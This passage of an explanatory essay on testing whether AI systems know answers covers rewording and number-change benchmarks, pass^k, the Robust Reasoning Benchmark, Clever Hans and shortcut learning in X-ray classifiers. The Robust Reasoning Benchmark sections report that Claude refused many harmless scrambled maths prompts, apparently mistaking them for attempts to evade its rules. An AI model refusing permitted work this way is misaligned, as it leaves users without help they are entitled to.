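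The fall when the models wrote out their working is more informative, because the scoring was the same in both conditions. It suggests that a model can reach its answer by a different process when it can work through the problem. Liu and colleagues also reworded the problems without changing their answers. When the models wrote out their working, they solved at least 99% of the reworded English problems, which a model that had only stored the original wording would have struggled to do.

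Writing out more reasoning doesn't always tie a model's answers more closely to the text it is given. Tighidet and colleagues compared two versions of a small model, one of which had been trained to write out its reasoning. That version scored 15.0 points higher on reasoning questions about real articles but only 12.6 points higher on those about invented articles, so the gap between real and invented articles grew.

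### Old methods on new problems

If changing 45 to 48 leaves the method the same, a model can pass the test by learning a method for bakery problems. That is usually good, since teachers want pupils to do the same. But the model might also use that method on a similar-looking problem that needs a different one.

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with 279 hard competition problems. Graduate students wrote two variants of each problem, changing as little of the text as they could. Both variants had new answers, but the original method still worked only on the simple variant, not the hard one. The table gives the percentage of right answers for four of the 18 models tested.

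| Model | Original problems | Simple variants | Hard variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, shows the clearest sign of recall. The original problems come from a collection split into problems for training models and problems for testing them. MetaMath-13B solved 32% of the original training problems but only 5% of the original test problems. When Huang and colleagues made simple changes to the training problems, it solved 7%, so most of its success evidently didn't carry over to problems that the same methods would solve.

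At the other extreme, o1-mini did no worse on the simple variants than on the original problems. It did much worse on the hard variants, but those are harder by design, and a good mathematician would probably get fewer of them right too. The drop alone therefore can't show that o1-mini had been relying on memory, so Huang and colleagues had to examine its mistakes.

One of the original problems is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table are sitting in consecutive seats. The answer is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three give presentations in a particular order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The second presenter is in the middle in a third of the consecutive seatings, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this wrong in half of 20 trials. In about 30% of its mistakes, it reduced the problem to the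 original one and answered 1/12.

From a sample of 20 errors, Huang and colleagues blamed memorisation for about 40% of o1-mini's mistakes and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The sample is so small that eight errors out of 20 would be compatible with a true share between 22% and 61%. The cause is also uncertain, since a student who had never seen the original problem might overlook the order of the presenters too.

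Huang and colleagues ran a better experiment, which doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the errors. They showed the models the original problem and its solution before giving them the hard variant. This helped with some variants, but the models failed others that they had solved without seeing the original. The net gain was under five points for most models. Because the same model faced the same problem with and without the old solution, the new failures are good evidence that an old solution can mislead a model.

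Whether this counts as memorisation depends partly on how the word is defined. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) reserves it for reproducing earlier text almost exactly, which typically works only if the wording has hardly changed. Huang and colleagues found almost no copying of that kind. A model that misapplies a method is doing some reasoning, but not enough to detect that the problem has changed.

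People also keep using a familiar method when the problem changes. In experiments that the psychologist Abraham Luchins published in 1942, people solved several problems about measuring water with jugs, all by the same method. Many kept using it when there was a much simpler one, and some got stuck on a problem where it no longer worked. We wouldn't usually say they hadn't known the answers to the earlier problems.

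A similar doubt applies to the counterfactual tasks that Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave to language models in 2023. These were familiar tasks with changed rules, such as addition in base 9, where 45 + 27 is 73. GPT-4 rarely erred in base 10 but did much worse in base 9, which is good evidence that its skill was narrower than "addition". Most people would need a pencil for sums in base 9, which suggests that their skill is narrower too. GPT-4's errors don't show that it didn't know that 45 + 27 is 72 in ordinary arithmetic, because a sum in base 9 may be too remote to count as a neighbouring question. A current model that can run code could convert the numbers to base 10 and back, but the test would then measure a different process.

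The hard variants in *MATH-Perturb* are worded much like the originals but can require very different mathematics. The simple variants are therefore a fairer test of a single answer, while the hard ones are more useful for deciding how far to trust the model on new problems.

### When none of the options is right

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions from a medical benchmark and replaced the right option with "None of the other answers", which then became the right answer. *None of the Others* (2025) had already proposed this technique for multiple-choice tests in general.

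All six models did worse on the changed questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8% and o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. Both are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before they answer. The others lost much more. GPT-4o fell from 85.3% to 48.5% and Llama-3.3-70B from 80.9% to 42.6%.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model would have kept its score if it truly reasoned, because the medical reasoning hadn't changed. But I doubt many doctors would find the two versions equally easy.

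Choosing the best of several treatments only requires comparing them, whereas choosing "none" requires being confident that every other option is wrong. Medical questions often ask for the most suitable next step, and a slightly less suitable one may still be defensible. Bedi and colleagues started with 100 questions and kept 68 after a clinician checked the changed versions. Without that check, the test might have marked some reasonable answers wrong. They didn't test doctors, so we can't tell how much of the drop in accuracy is specific to AI.

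The test also removes the old answer from the list, so it can't measure how often a model would have repeated it. A model that recalled the old answer and a model that was unable to reject all the options would both pick a wrong option.

The large drops are hard to attribute to chance, even with 68 questions. The smallest is a net loss of six questions. The precise margins are uncertain because the paper's text and table are inconsistent for three of the models, and its confidence intervals seem to be based on 74 questions rather than 68.

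It would be better to change the patient's details than to delete an option. If the right answer is amoxicillin, the assessor can add that the patient has a severe penicillin allergy, which makes another drug on the list correct. Amoxicillin stays on the list, and a model that still picks it has made a mistake that would matter in a clinic. This takes longer, because a clinician has to check that exactly one of the remaining drugs is now right.

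### Larger numbers and small drops

Changing the numbers in school maths problems became a popular test of language models after Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) published *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 problems into templates, made 50 versions of each and tested 25 models. They reported that performance fell on the new versions and suggested that the models were imitating steps from their training data instead of reasoning. Even in 2024, though, the drop was negligible for some models, including GPT-4o.

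In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the main test on 20 of the models and found much weaker evidence. After they allowed for the fact that fifty versions of one problem aren't independent questions, only eight models showed a statistically significant change. At the usual 5% level, about one model in 20 will show such a change by luck.

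The new versions also contained larger numbers. To measure this, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as figures in each question:

γ = log(n₁) + log(n₂) + …

For the bakery problem, with 6, 12 and 45, γ is about 3.51. Changing 45 to 48 raises it only to 3.54, but with 60 trays of 120 rolls and 450 sold it would be 6.51. The measure is crude, since γ is slightly higher for the version with 50 rolls than for the original, although that version needs no borrowing. Even so, allowing for the size of the numbers made the drop statistically insignificant in four of the eight models.

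The remaining drops seemed to have different causes. For example, a small model called phi-2 no longer did worse on the variants when it could write a program to do the arithmetic, so it had probably been struggling with calculation. For just two models, learned patterns were the only explanation Długosz and colleagues could offer. All 20 models were fairly small and came from the period of the original study, so the results are more useful for interpreting such tests than for judging what the best models can do now.

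Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant statements to some problems. In the bakery problem, such a statement might be that two of the trays were new. Accuracy fell by up to 65%. Strictly speaking, this is an adherence test, because the right answer stays the same. Długosz and colleagues didn't repeat it.

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) adds red herrings to graduate-level economics problems and compares results on each problem with and without them. Later models seem to cope better with some kinds of clutter. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) alters the text of competition problems in 13 ways. The leading models were largely unaffected, apart from Claude, which refused many of the altered prompts, but some models with published weights lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average.

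Variants become less useful soon after someone publishes them. The training data of a model trained after early 2025 may include the *MATH-Perturb* problems, so a high score on them now would be weaker evidence than it was at first. Templates stay useful longer because an assessor can fill them with new numbers. A model could learn a template too, but to get every new version right it would need a method that works for any numbers, which is most of what the test was meant to detect.

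### Facts that change over time

The right answer to some questions can change while the wording stays the same. For example, "Who is the mayor?" has a new right answer when a town elects a new mayor. Questions like this are natural variation tests for facts that aren't in the prompt.

Suppose an assessor picks 100 public offices, 20 of which have changed hands since the model's training data ended. The assessor asks the model about each office twice, once with web search off and once with it on. The figures below are invented but show a typical pattern.

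| Method | 80 offices with no change | 20 offices with a new holder | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall from the weights | 78 right | 0 right, 20 former holders named | 78% |
| Live search | 77 right | 18 right, 2 former holders named | 95% |

The two methods are almost equally accurate on the offices that haven't changed, so a test made up only of those wouldn't show the difference between them. On the offices that have changed, recall gives the old answer every time, as we would expect when the change came after training.

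It is less clear whether the model knows who holds the 78 offices it gets right from memory. A woman back from a year in Antarctica may still correctly believe that Mrs Brown is mayor. If one office in five changes hands in that time, her belief could easily have been false, so it isn't safe. She has a better claim to know that the same king is on the throne if he is young and healthy. Likewise, recall can be good enough for facts that rarely change but poor for those that often do, even when the model answers both equally fluently.

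Recall can also lag behind changes that happened before the training data ended. If a mayor served for 12 years and lost her office two months before that date, most of the text about the town will still name her. To measure this, an assessor should include offices that changed hands at various times before the data ended, since it may not cover them all equally well.

With live search, a model's answer can change as web pages report changes in the world, but only if the model actually searches. Many products leave that decision to the model, which may not look up a question it can already answer. The assessor should therefore check the log of each run and separately score the answers that came from memory.

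When the model does search, the page may contradict its memory. *MemoReason* offers fairly reassuring evidence on such conflicts. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced 80% of the names and figures in the articles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 91.9% of the time, about the same as when they replaced all of them. An assessor can test a particular product by making its search tool return a page that names an invented new mayor. The model's answer follows the page if it names the new mayor, and its memory if it still names the old one. Even if the model follows the page, someone still has to check how promptly the real website records a change.

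A model may also say that its information could be out of date and decline to name anyone. The assessor should count this separately from a wrong answer, because a model that declines has no false belief about who the mayor is and hasn't misled the user. But if it declines for all 100 offices, it hasn't shown that it knows who holds any of them.

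## Adherence tests: changing only what should not matter

An adherence test, unlike a variation test, keeps the correct answer to the bakery problem at 27 and checks whether the model still gives it. The assessor can reword or reformat the question, or ask the identical question many times. Both methods are relevant to Nozick's adherence condition, which requires that the belief would survive slightly different circumstances.

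Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows how much its answer depends on random token sampling. Many programs can turn this randomness off by always choosing the most probable token, and repetition then reveals very little. Rewording the question can still change the answer, because the model receives different input. A model could answer 27 every time to one wording and 33 every time to another.

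### Confirming that a change is irrelevant

Suppose an assessor rewrites "6 trays with 12 rolls each" as "half a dozen trays with a dozen rolls each". This seemingly harmless change could alter the answer, because a baker's dozen is 13. A reader who took "a dozen rolls" to mean 13 would count 78 rolls, subtract 45 and answer 33, which is one of the wrong options in the original problem.

The safest check is to give the new version to people who haven't seen the original and find out whether they reach the same answer. Mechanical changes are easier to check, because a program can undo them and compare the result with the original.

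In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reword questions and check that each rewording asked for the same information as the original. Another program then tested whether each version implied the other. People judged about 1,250 of the pairs and said that both questions asked exactly the same thing in 92–98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

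Even a few bad rewordings matter if the model has to get every version right. If 5% of rewordings change the meaning and each question has five, about 23% of questions will have at least one faulty version (1 − 0.95^5). Faghih and colleagues report that their conclusions held under stricter checks by several judges.

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) used only language models to check their rewordings. One of their problems gives the thicknesses of four books and asks for the total. A rewording turned it into a series of questions, starting with how much thinner the third book is than the second. The model Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information, and the paper counts this as a failure. But the paper prints the rewording in shortened form, and that form gives no thicknesses. If the full version also omitted them, Phi-4 was right that it lacked the information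 to answer.

The models lost 48.9% of their correct answers after rewordings of this kind, more than after any other change in the study, and only 11.7% after extra spaces were added. It would have been useful to have people check the most damaging rewordings.

### Repeating the question

Each repeat should start a new conversation, or the model will see its earlier answer. The assessor should also check that the product isn't returning a stored copy of its first answer.

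If a system answers a question correctly 90% of the time on independent tries, its chance of being right on all eight tries is 0.9^8, or about 43%. Eight repeats therefore have only a 57% chance of catching an error, and an assessor would need 29 to raise that to 95%.

Repeating the bakery problem measures how dependable a model is on that problem, but more repeats can't make up for too few problems when measuring how dependable it is on school arithmetic. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each. The average success rate was 48%, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks would have given a standard error of only 2.5 points.

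### Right once or right every time

Researchers summarise repeated attempts in two ways that are easy to confuse. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and *pass^k* is the chance that all of them are. If each attempt has an independent chance p of being right, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

| Chance of being right on one try | Right at least once in eight | Right all eight times |
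|---|---|---|
| 90% | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 57% | almost 0% |

Pass@k is useful when something can pick out the successful attempt. A 2021 paper on writing computer code, described in *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), made the measure known, and software can often test code before anyone uses it. But the pupil with the bakery problem asks once and copies the answer. A system that is right half the time has a nearly perfect pass@8, yet she could easily have seen a wrong answer. Only pass^k bears on adherence, because adherence requires the system to keep giving the right answer.

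The pupil's chatbot answered 27 in 19 runs out of 20. The unbiased estimate of pass^8 is the share of all possible groups of eight runs that contain no error, which is 60% here. Calculating 0.95^8 instead gives 66%, but Milletarì and Kundu explain that this method gives results that are too high on average.

Requiring every answer to be right is very strict. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) describes a measure that allows a set number of failures. This measure is closer to Roush's version of tracking, which requires only a high probability.

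Average accuracy doesn't show how often a system gets a question right on every try. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. Another always gets 80 of them right and has a 50% chance on each of the other 20. Both average 90%, but if each question is asked eight times, the first will get all eight tries right on about 43 questions and the second on about 80. The assessor therefore has to calculate pass^k for each question and then average the results.

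This happens with real systems too. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 45 auditing tasks, running each model eight times on every task. A model had to fill in a spreadsheet from a folder of company records, and it passed only if it met every criterion that applied.

| Model | Average pass rate | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
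| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 87% | 44% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 44% | 18% |

Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have almost the same average, but Gemini passed eight of the tasks every time, while there was no task that Kimi passed every time. If Claude Opus 5.5 had a 69% chance of passing each run on every task, it would have passed all eight runs on only about 5% of tasks. It actually did so on 44%, so it was very dependable on some tasks and unreliable on others. Another language model graded some of the work, so part of the variation between runs may have come from the grader.

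### Rewording the question and moving the options

Yanai Elazar and colleagues reported in 2021 that language models often gave inconsistent answers to reworded factual queries. Those models were far weaker than today's chatbots, but later studies have found the same problem in more capable models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded whole benchmarks. According to Faghih and colleagues, the models' scores dropped but their ranking stayed largely the same.

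Faghih and colleagues looked at individual questions as well as average scores. They tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems, with the randomness turned off. On one set of school maths problems, GPT-4.1 got 94.0% right in the original wording and averaged 89.7% over all the wordings, but on 15% of the problems it got some wordings right and others wrong. On factual questions, one small model scored 16.9% both on the original wording and when the researchers took its most common result across wordings, even though the two results differed on 23% of the questions. Some of these differences were between a wrong answer and declining to answer.

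In *The Wording Effect*, Phi-4 correctly answered 93.4% of the same kind of school problems in their original wording. It answered only 38.2% correctly in every wording, and 99.2% correctly in at least one. The 38.2% is low partly because each problem was asked so many times. The study had about 20 rewordings per problem on average, and a model with an independent 95% chance of answering each one correctly would get all 20 right only 36% of the time.

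The size of this effect depends heavily on the rewordings. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B on the same benchmark of school maths problems, GSM8K, and found similar accuracy on the original wording. Faghih and colleagues found mixed results on 28% of the problems, while Thakur and colleagues found them on 79%. Thakur and colleagues' changes went further, such as rewriting a problem as a programming task or setting it in an artist's studio. A percentage of "unstable" questions therefore means little without a list of the changes.

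Thakur and colleagues also estimated how many rewordings an assessor needs. One random rewording revealed 30% of the problems that their full set had shown to be unstable, five revealed 74% and ten revealed 93%. Five to ten rewordings per question is a reasonable target, though a larger or stranger set would probably have found more unstable problems. The model's confidence is a poor substitute for testing. Even for the correct answers to which models had assigned the highest probabilities, nearly one in five rewordings of the question produced a wrong answer.

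An assessor can also reorder the options in a multiple-choice test. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) reports that its two models lost only about one percentage point when the wrong options changed places. It also cites a 2025 study in which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 4–6% on medical questions.

If a test shuffles only the wrong options and leaves 27 in third place, a model that always picks the third option will still get the problem right. It's better to put 27 in each of the four positions in turn. That model will then be right once in four tries, and a model that guesses at random will have a 1 in 256 chance of getting all four right.

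### The Robust Reasoning Benchmark

The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (April 2026) uses much stranger changes. Pavel Golikov and colleagues took problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, and disguised the text in 13 ways without changing the mathematics.

| Kind of change | The 13 versions |
|---|---|
| Altered words | Adding "not not" before numbers and adjectives; replacing words with their opposites; wrapping terms in meaningless notation, such as "3(p)" for "p" |
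| Two problems mixed together | Alternating their lines, their words or their individual characters |
| Reversed order | Reversing the sentences, the words, or the letters within each word |
| Text arranged as a picture | Zigzagging across several rows; running round the edge of a rectangle; snaking through a grid row by row or column by column |

The prompt included instructions for undoing every change except the double negatives, which needed no explanation. The models were told to recover the original problem before solving it. Golikov and colleagues used programs to confirm that the original text could be recovered.

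They gave each of three closed models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus) eight attempts at each problem, and each of five open-weight models (Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B, gpt-oss-120b and two sizes of Nemotron) 16 attempts.

GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3% of its accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, so both could usually recover a disguised problem and still solve it. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, which Golikov and colleagues attribute to refusals. They suspect its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to get round its rules. Among the open models, Qwen3-30B lost 47% and the smaller Nemotron lost 53%.

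The open models did fairly well when words were altered but badly when letters were scattered. Qwen3-30B and the DeepSeek model got nothing right when the text zigzagged across rows or when two problems alternated character by character. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text snaked through the grid row by row and 65% when it went column by column, while Qwen3-30B's score fell from 16% to about 1%.

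Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open models' reasoning is overfitted to standard formatting. That may be true, but the benchmark scores only the final answer, so it can't distinguish a model that reasons badly from one that can't unscramble the problem and never attempts the mathematics. The benchmark also marks an answer wrong if the model reaches the 32,000-token limit. The smaller Nemotron averaged 27,000 tokens on the rectangle version and got none right, so it may well have reached the limit on many attempts.

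The philosophical definition of adherence also gives a reason not to read too much into these failures. Adherence concerns slightly different circumstances, and people rarely send a chatbot questions written in a zigzag. Passing such a test is impressive, but failing it is little evidence about whether the model would have answered an ordinary rewording correctly.

In another experiment in the same paper, Golikov and colleagues put several unrelated problems in one prompt, without scrambling the text, and scored only the answer to the last. The earlier problems shouldn't affect that answer, but all five open models became less accurate, while the closed models were less affected. This is a more relevant test of adherence than any of the 13 disguises, because people often ask a chatbot several things in one conversation.

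### What a failure shows

A model that fails an adherence test may lack the knowledge, have it but fail to express it, or have misunderstood the question. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) attributes failures on altered benchmarks to a lack of robustness or to overfitting to public datasets. Both can be true of a model, but neither explains what went wrong with a particular answer.

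In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, what speakers know of their language, from *performance*, what they do with it on a given occasion. A tired speaker may produce an ungrammatical sentence and still know the grammar. Similarly, a model might be able to solve the bakery problem but pick the wrong letter after the options move.

A defender of the model can excuse any failure as poor performance, so the excuse is worth taking seriously only if it names an obstacle that the assessor can remove. If the supposed obstacle is the scrambled text, the assessor can ask the model to restore the text without solving the problem, then give it the clean version in a new conversation. A model that can't restore the text but solves the clean version every time had trouble with the format. If it still gives 27, 33 and 34 on different runs of the clean version, the format doesn't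 explain the failure.

The record of the run can also help explain a failure. A refusal or an answer cut off at the token limit is no evidence that the model believes something false. If the written working reaches 27 but the final line gives the letter for 33, the mistake was probably in reporting the answer. Written working may not describe how the model reached its answer, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

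Pass@k is relevant to competence, although it doesn't measure adherence. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) defends it as a test of abilities that a single attempt can miss. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that with too many attempts, flawed reasoning can reach the right answer by chance. The risk depends on how easy the answer is to guess. Eight random guesses at a four-option question will include the right answer about 90% of the time. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so eight random guesses would succeed less than 1% of the time, and a single correct answer is much better evidence of ability.

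Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after extra training on business tasks. Its average success rate rose by 4 to 15 percentage points in all five areas, but with 20 attempts per task, the two versions succeeded at least once on almost the same share of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu infer that the training mostly made the model more consistent at tasks it could already sometimes do. That fits the idea that the earlier version had some competence it often failed to use.

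Faghih and colleagues make a similar claim about facts. They treat a correct answer to any one wording of a question as a sign of knowledge that the model doesn't always retrieve. When they had models write several rewordings before answering, six of seven gave more correct answers.

GPT-3.5's results don't support their explanation very well. Its correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to answer much less often. Of the questions it attempted, it got 19% right before and only 15% afterwards, so it seems to have guessed more often. GPT-4.1's results are better evidence of hidden knowledge, since its correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% with almost no increase in wrong ones.

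Even good evidence that a model is competent doesn't show that it knew the answer on a particular occasion. Radford's quiz contestant Albert got most of his answers right. A model that names the right date in one run out of eight and wrong dates in the rest has a much weaker claim to knowledge than he does, and will probably mislead a user who asks once.

### Why passing is not enough

The pupil who writes 27 under every subtraction problem will pass any adherence test on the bakery problem without tracking the truth. The same is true of the program that prints "healthy" for every X-ray when it is tested on healthy patients.

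Testing several questions with different answers will expose someone who always writes 27, but not a model that has memorised each answer separately. Such a model could recognise many rewordings of the bakery problem and recall 27 each time. It could also ignore irrelevant remarks like those in *GSM-Symbolic* and stay accurate on the questions in *MemoReason* whose answers didn't change.

The assessor can deal with this by rewording the variants too. For example, they might write five versions of the problem in which the baker sells 45 rolls and five in which he sells 48, and vary the position of the correct option in both sets. A model passes only if it answers 27 every time in the first set and 24 every time in the second, which it can't do just by recalling 27 or favouring the third option.

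## Robustness tests: finding shortcuts by changing the conditions of use

A system can pass the variation and adherence tests on the bakery problem and still rely on a cue that has nothing to do with subtraction. In Germany in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to his questioner's unconscious movements. A robustness test can expose reliance on such a cue by changing the conditions so that the cue no longer goes with the right answer.

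### Clever Hans

Clever Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher who exhibited him around the country. Hans tapped his hoof to answer questions about sums, dates and musical chords. In 1904 a panel of 13 people, including a vet, a circus manager and several schoolteachers, concluded that nobody was using tricks. Hans would have passed a variation test, because he tapped a new answer when the sum changed, and he also answered people other than his owner.

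In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes varying whether the questioner knew the answer. The horse Hans got 90–100% of the questions right when the questioner knew the answer, but at most 10% when the questioner didn't. Pfungst attributed these few correct answers to chance.

Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders to find out whether he was seeing a cue. With the blinders on, Hans gave only 2 right answers in 35 tests when he couldn't see the questioner, but he was right in 89% of 56 tests when he could. The blinders alone therefore can't have caused the failures.

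Some earlier tests had misled people because they didn't remove the cue completely. With smaller blinders, Hans was right in 24% of the 25 tests in which he couldn't see the questioner, and in 72% of another 39 in which he might have glimpsed him. Von Osten counted the doubtful tests as unseen, which made Hans appear to be right more than half the time without seeing the questioner.

The cue was a tiny movement of the questioner's head. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up a little without the questioner meaning it to, and he stopped. Pfungst reports that anyone who knew these signs could control the horse's answers by making them deliberately.

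Hans's answers tracked the truth while he could see a questioner who knew the answer, in the sense that he would have tapped a different number if the right answer had been different. But he was following what the questioner expected, so he would presumably have given a wrong answer to someone who had miscalculated, and he was no use to a questioner who wanted to learn the answer from him.

### Shortcut learning

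Neural networks can pick up unintended cues too. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world use.

Geirhos and colleagues' simplest example is a small network they trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When they removed the link between shape and position, the network did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions.

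Developers usually set aside a random part of their data for testing, so a cue that works in the training pictures also works in the test pictures. A program that recognised shapes would therefore have got the same score as one that recognised positions, or one that counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. People would naturally go by shape, but nothing in the training data favoured it.

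A shortcut can rely on reasonable evidence. Cows spend a lot of time on grass, so grass in a picture makes a cow more likely. But Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that depended on such backgrounds so heavily that they failed to recognise a cow on a beach, or labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend a rule adapted from animal psychology. We shouldn't credit a system with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its results just as well. This is a sensible starting point, because people readily assume that a system that performs like a person uses the same method. But a system that relied on shortcuts would need a different one for each change in conditions, so if it stays accurate through many changes, the ability eventually becomes the simpler explanation.

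### The Covid-19 X-ray study

The Covid detector that Vandenburgh discusses comes from a real study. Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported programs that could detect the disease very accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what such programs had learned (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*). They used two collections of images, and the table gives the original size of each.

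| Collection | Covid-positive images | Covid-negative images |
|---|---|---|
| First | 408, taken from figures in scientific papers and from websites | 112,120, from one American hospital |
| Second | 1,596, from several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270, from one hospital in Valencia |

In the first collection, which resembled those earlier groups had used, the images for each diagnosis came from a different source. A network could therefore have classified every image correctly by detecting any consistent difference between the two sources. The second collection had the same weakness in principle, but DeGrave and colleagues expected it to matter less because the images came from one region.

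They trained networks on the first collection and tested them on unused images from both. The networks did very well on the first collection but lost half of their predictive performance on the second. The measure was *AUC*, the chance of ranking a positive image above a negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) describes the result as accuracy falling by half, but half of a perfect AUC of 1 is 0.5, which is no better than guessing. DeGrave and colleagues presumably mean that the networks lost half of their margin above chance.

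Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the other collection, which DeGrave and colleagues hadn't expected.

A drop like this could occur without shortcuts if the new cases were harder to detect. Doctors may be more likely to publish X-rays that show obvious signs of Covid, whereas many of the Spanish patients had tested positive but may not have had visible signs in their lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, but the drop remained. It also remained when they used simpler networks.

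They next made *saliency maps*, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed to the network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm, or the small letters that mark the left or right side of the body. Radiologists don't routinely check those last three for signs of Covid.

The most convincing evidence came from altered images. In one pair of X-rays, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's odds that the negative patient had Covid rose by a factor of about a million, and its odds for the positive patient fell by a factor of about 280. Of 1,000 swaps of randomly chosen patches of the same size, only 4 changed the negative image's result more, and none changed the positive image's result more. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners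 of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the odds of Covid.

The networks may have been using shortcuts even when they were right about images from the other collection. DeGrave and colleagues found that a network could learn to recognise a patient's sex and still do so at a new hospital. If more men than women have Covid at both hospitals, a program can use sex as a cue and testing it at the new hospital won't reveal this. From this finding and the loss of half the networks' performance, they conclude that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of that performance. This estimate is less certain than the result for the side markers, because differences in image quality could have caused some of the loss by making real signs harder to detect.

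According to the Allen School, DeGrave thought that such programs were rarely or never used clinically. Several hospitals had installed at least one of them, but possibly only for research.

### Testing on data from a new source

The simplest robustness test is to try a system on data from a new source, as DeGrave and colleagues did. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues had already done this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), using 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the network in that study had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token in the image. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, so the network could predict it reasonably well from the hospital alone.

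Results since then have been mixed. The 2025 review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* covers six studies, and in several of them performance barely fell at new sites. The AUC of a program that distinguishes Covid, influenza and healthy lungs in CT scans fell from 0.91 to 0.90, and that of a program for prostate cancer fell from 0.95 to 0.91. Large losses therefore aren't inevitable, but six studies are too few to show how common they are.

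*Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* (2026) tested whether programs trained to detect murmurs in heart-sound recordings also worked on recordings from other collections. Nine neural networks had AUCs of about 0.82 to 0.90 on recordings like those in their training data, but their results on two outside collections were very different from these and from each other. Two simpler programs didn't detect a single murmur in one of the collections. In the other, their AUCs were 0.31 and 0.32, worse than guessing, possibly because a cue that went with murmurs in the training recordings went with healthy hearts in the new ones.

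A drop in accuracy on data from a new source doesn't always mean that the system used a shortcut. In *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* (2023), a program's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a larger and more recent set of X-rays. By then many patients had been vaccinated, and their illness may also have differed in severity. Statisticians call a change in the mix of cases a *distribution shift*. A doctor who had learned to recognise Covid in early 2020 might have become less accurate for the same reasons.

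Assessors can also look for shortcuts in the data before testing a system. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes programs that are each designed to detect one possible shortcut, such as a difference in contrast. If such a program can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the shortcut is available to any system that trains on them. COVIDx, an early public collection of chest X-rays, contained shortcuts in sharpness and contrast, but three collections compiled by medical professionals did not. Those three collections could still contain other shortcuts, such as text on the images.

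### Swapping the background

An assessor who already suspects that a program relies on a particular cue can test this more directly by changing only that cue. Take Vandenburgh's example of telling gulls from warblers, and suppose that 95% of the pictured gulls are over water and 95% of the pictured warblers are on land. The table compares a program that recognises birds with 95% accuracy with one that uses only the background.

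| Test pictures | Program that uses the bird | Program that uses the background |
|---|---|---|
| The usual mix | 95% | 95% |
| Each bird equally often over water and on land | 95% | 50% |
| Every gull on land and every warbler over water | 95% | 0% |

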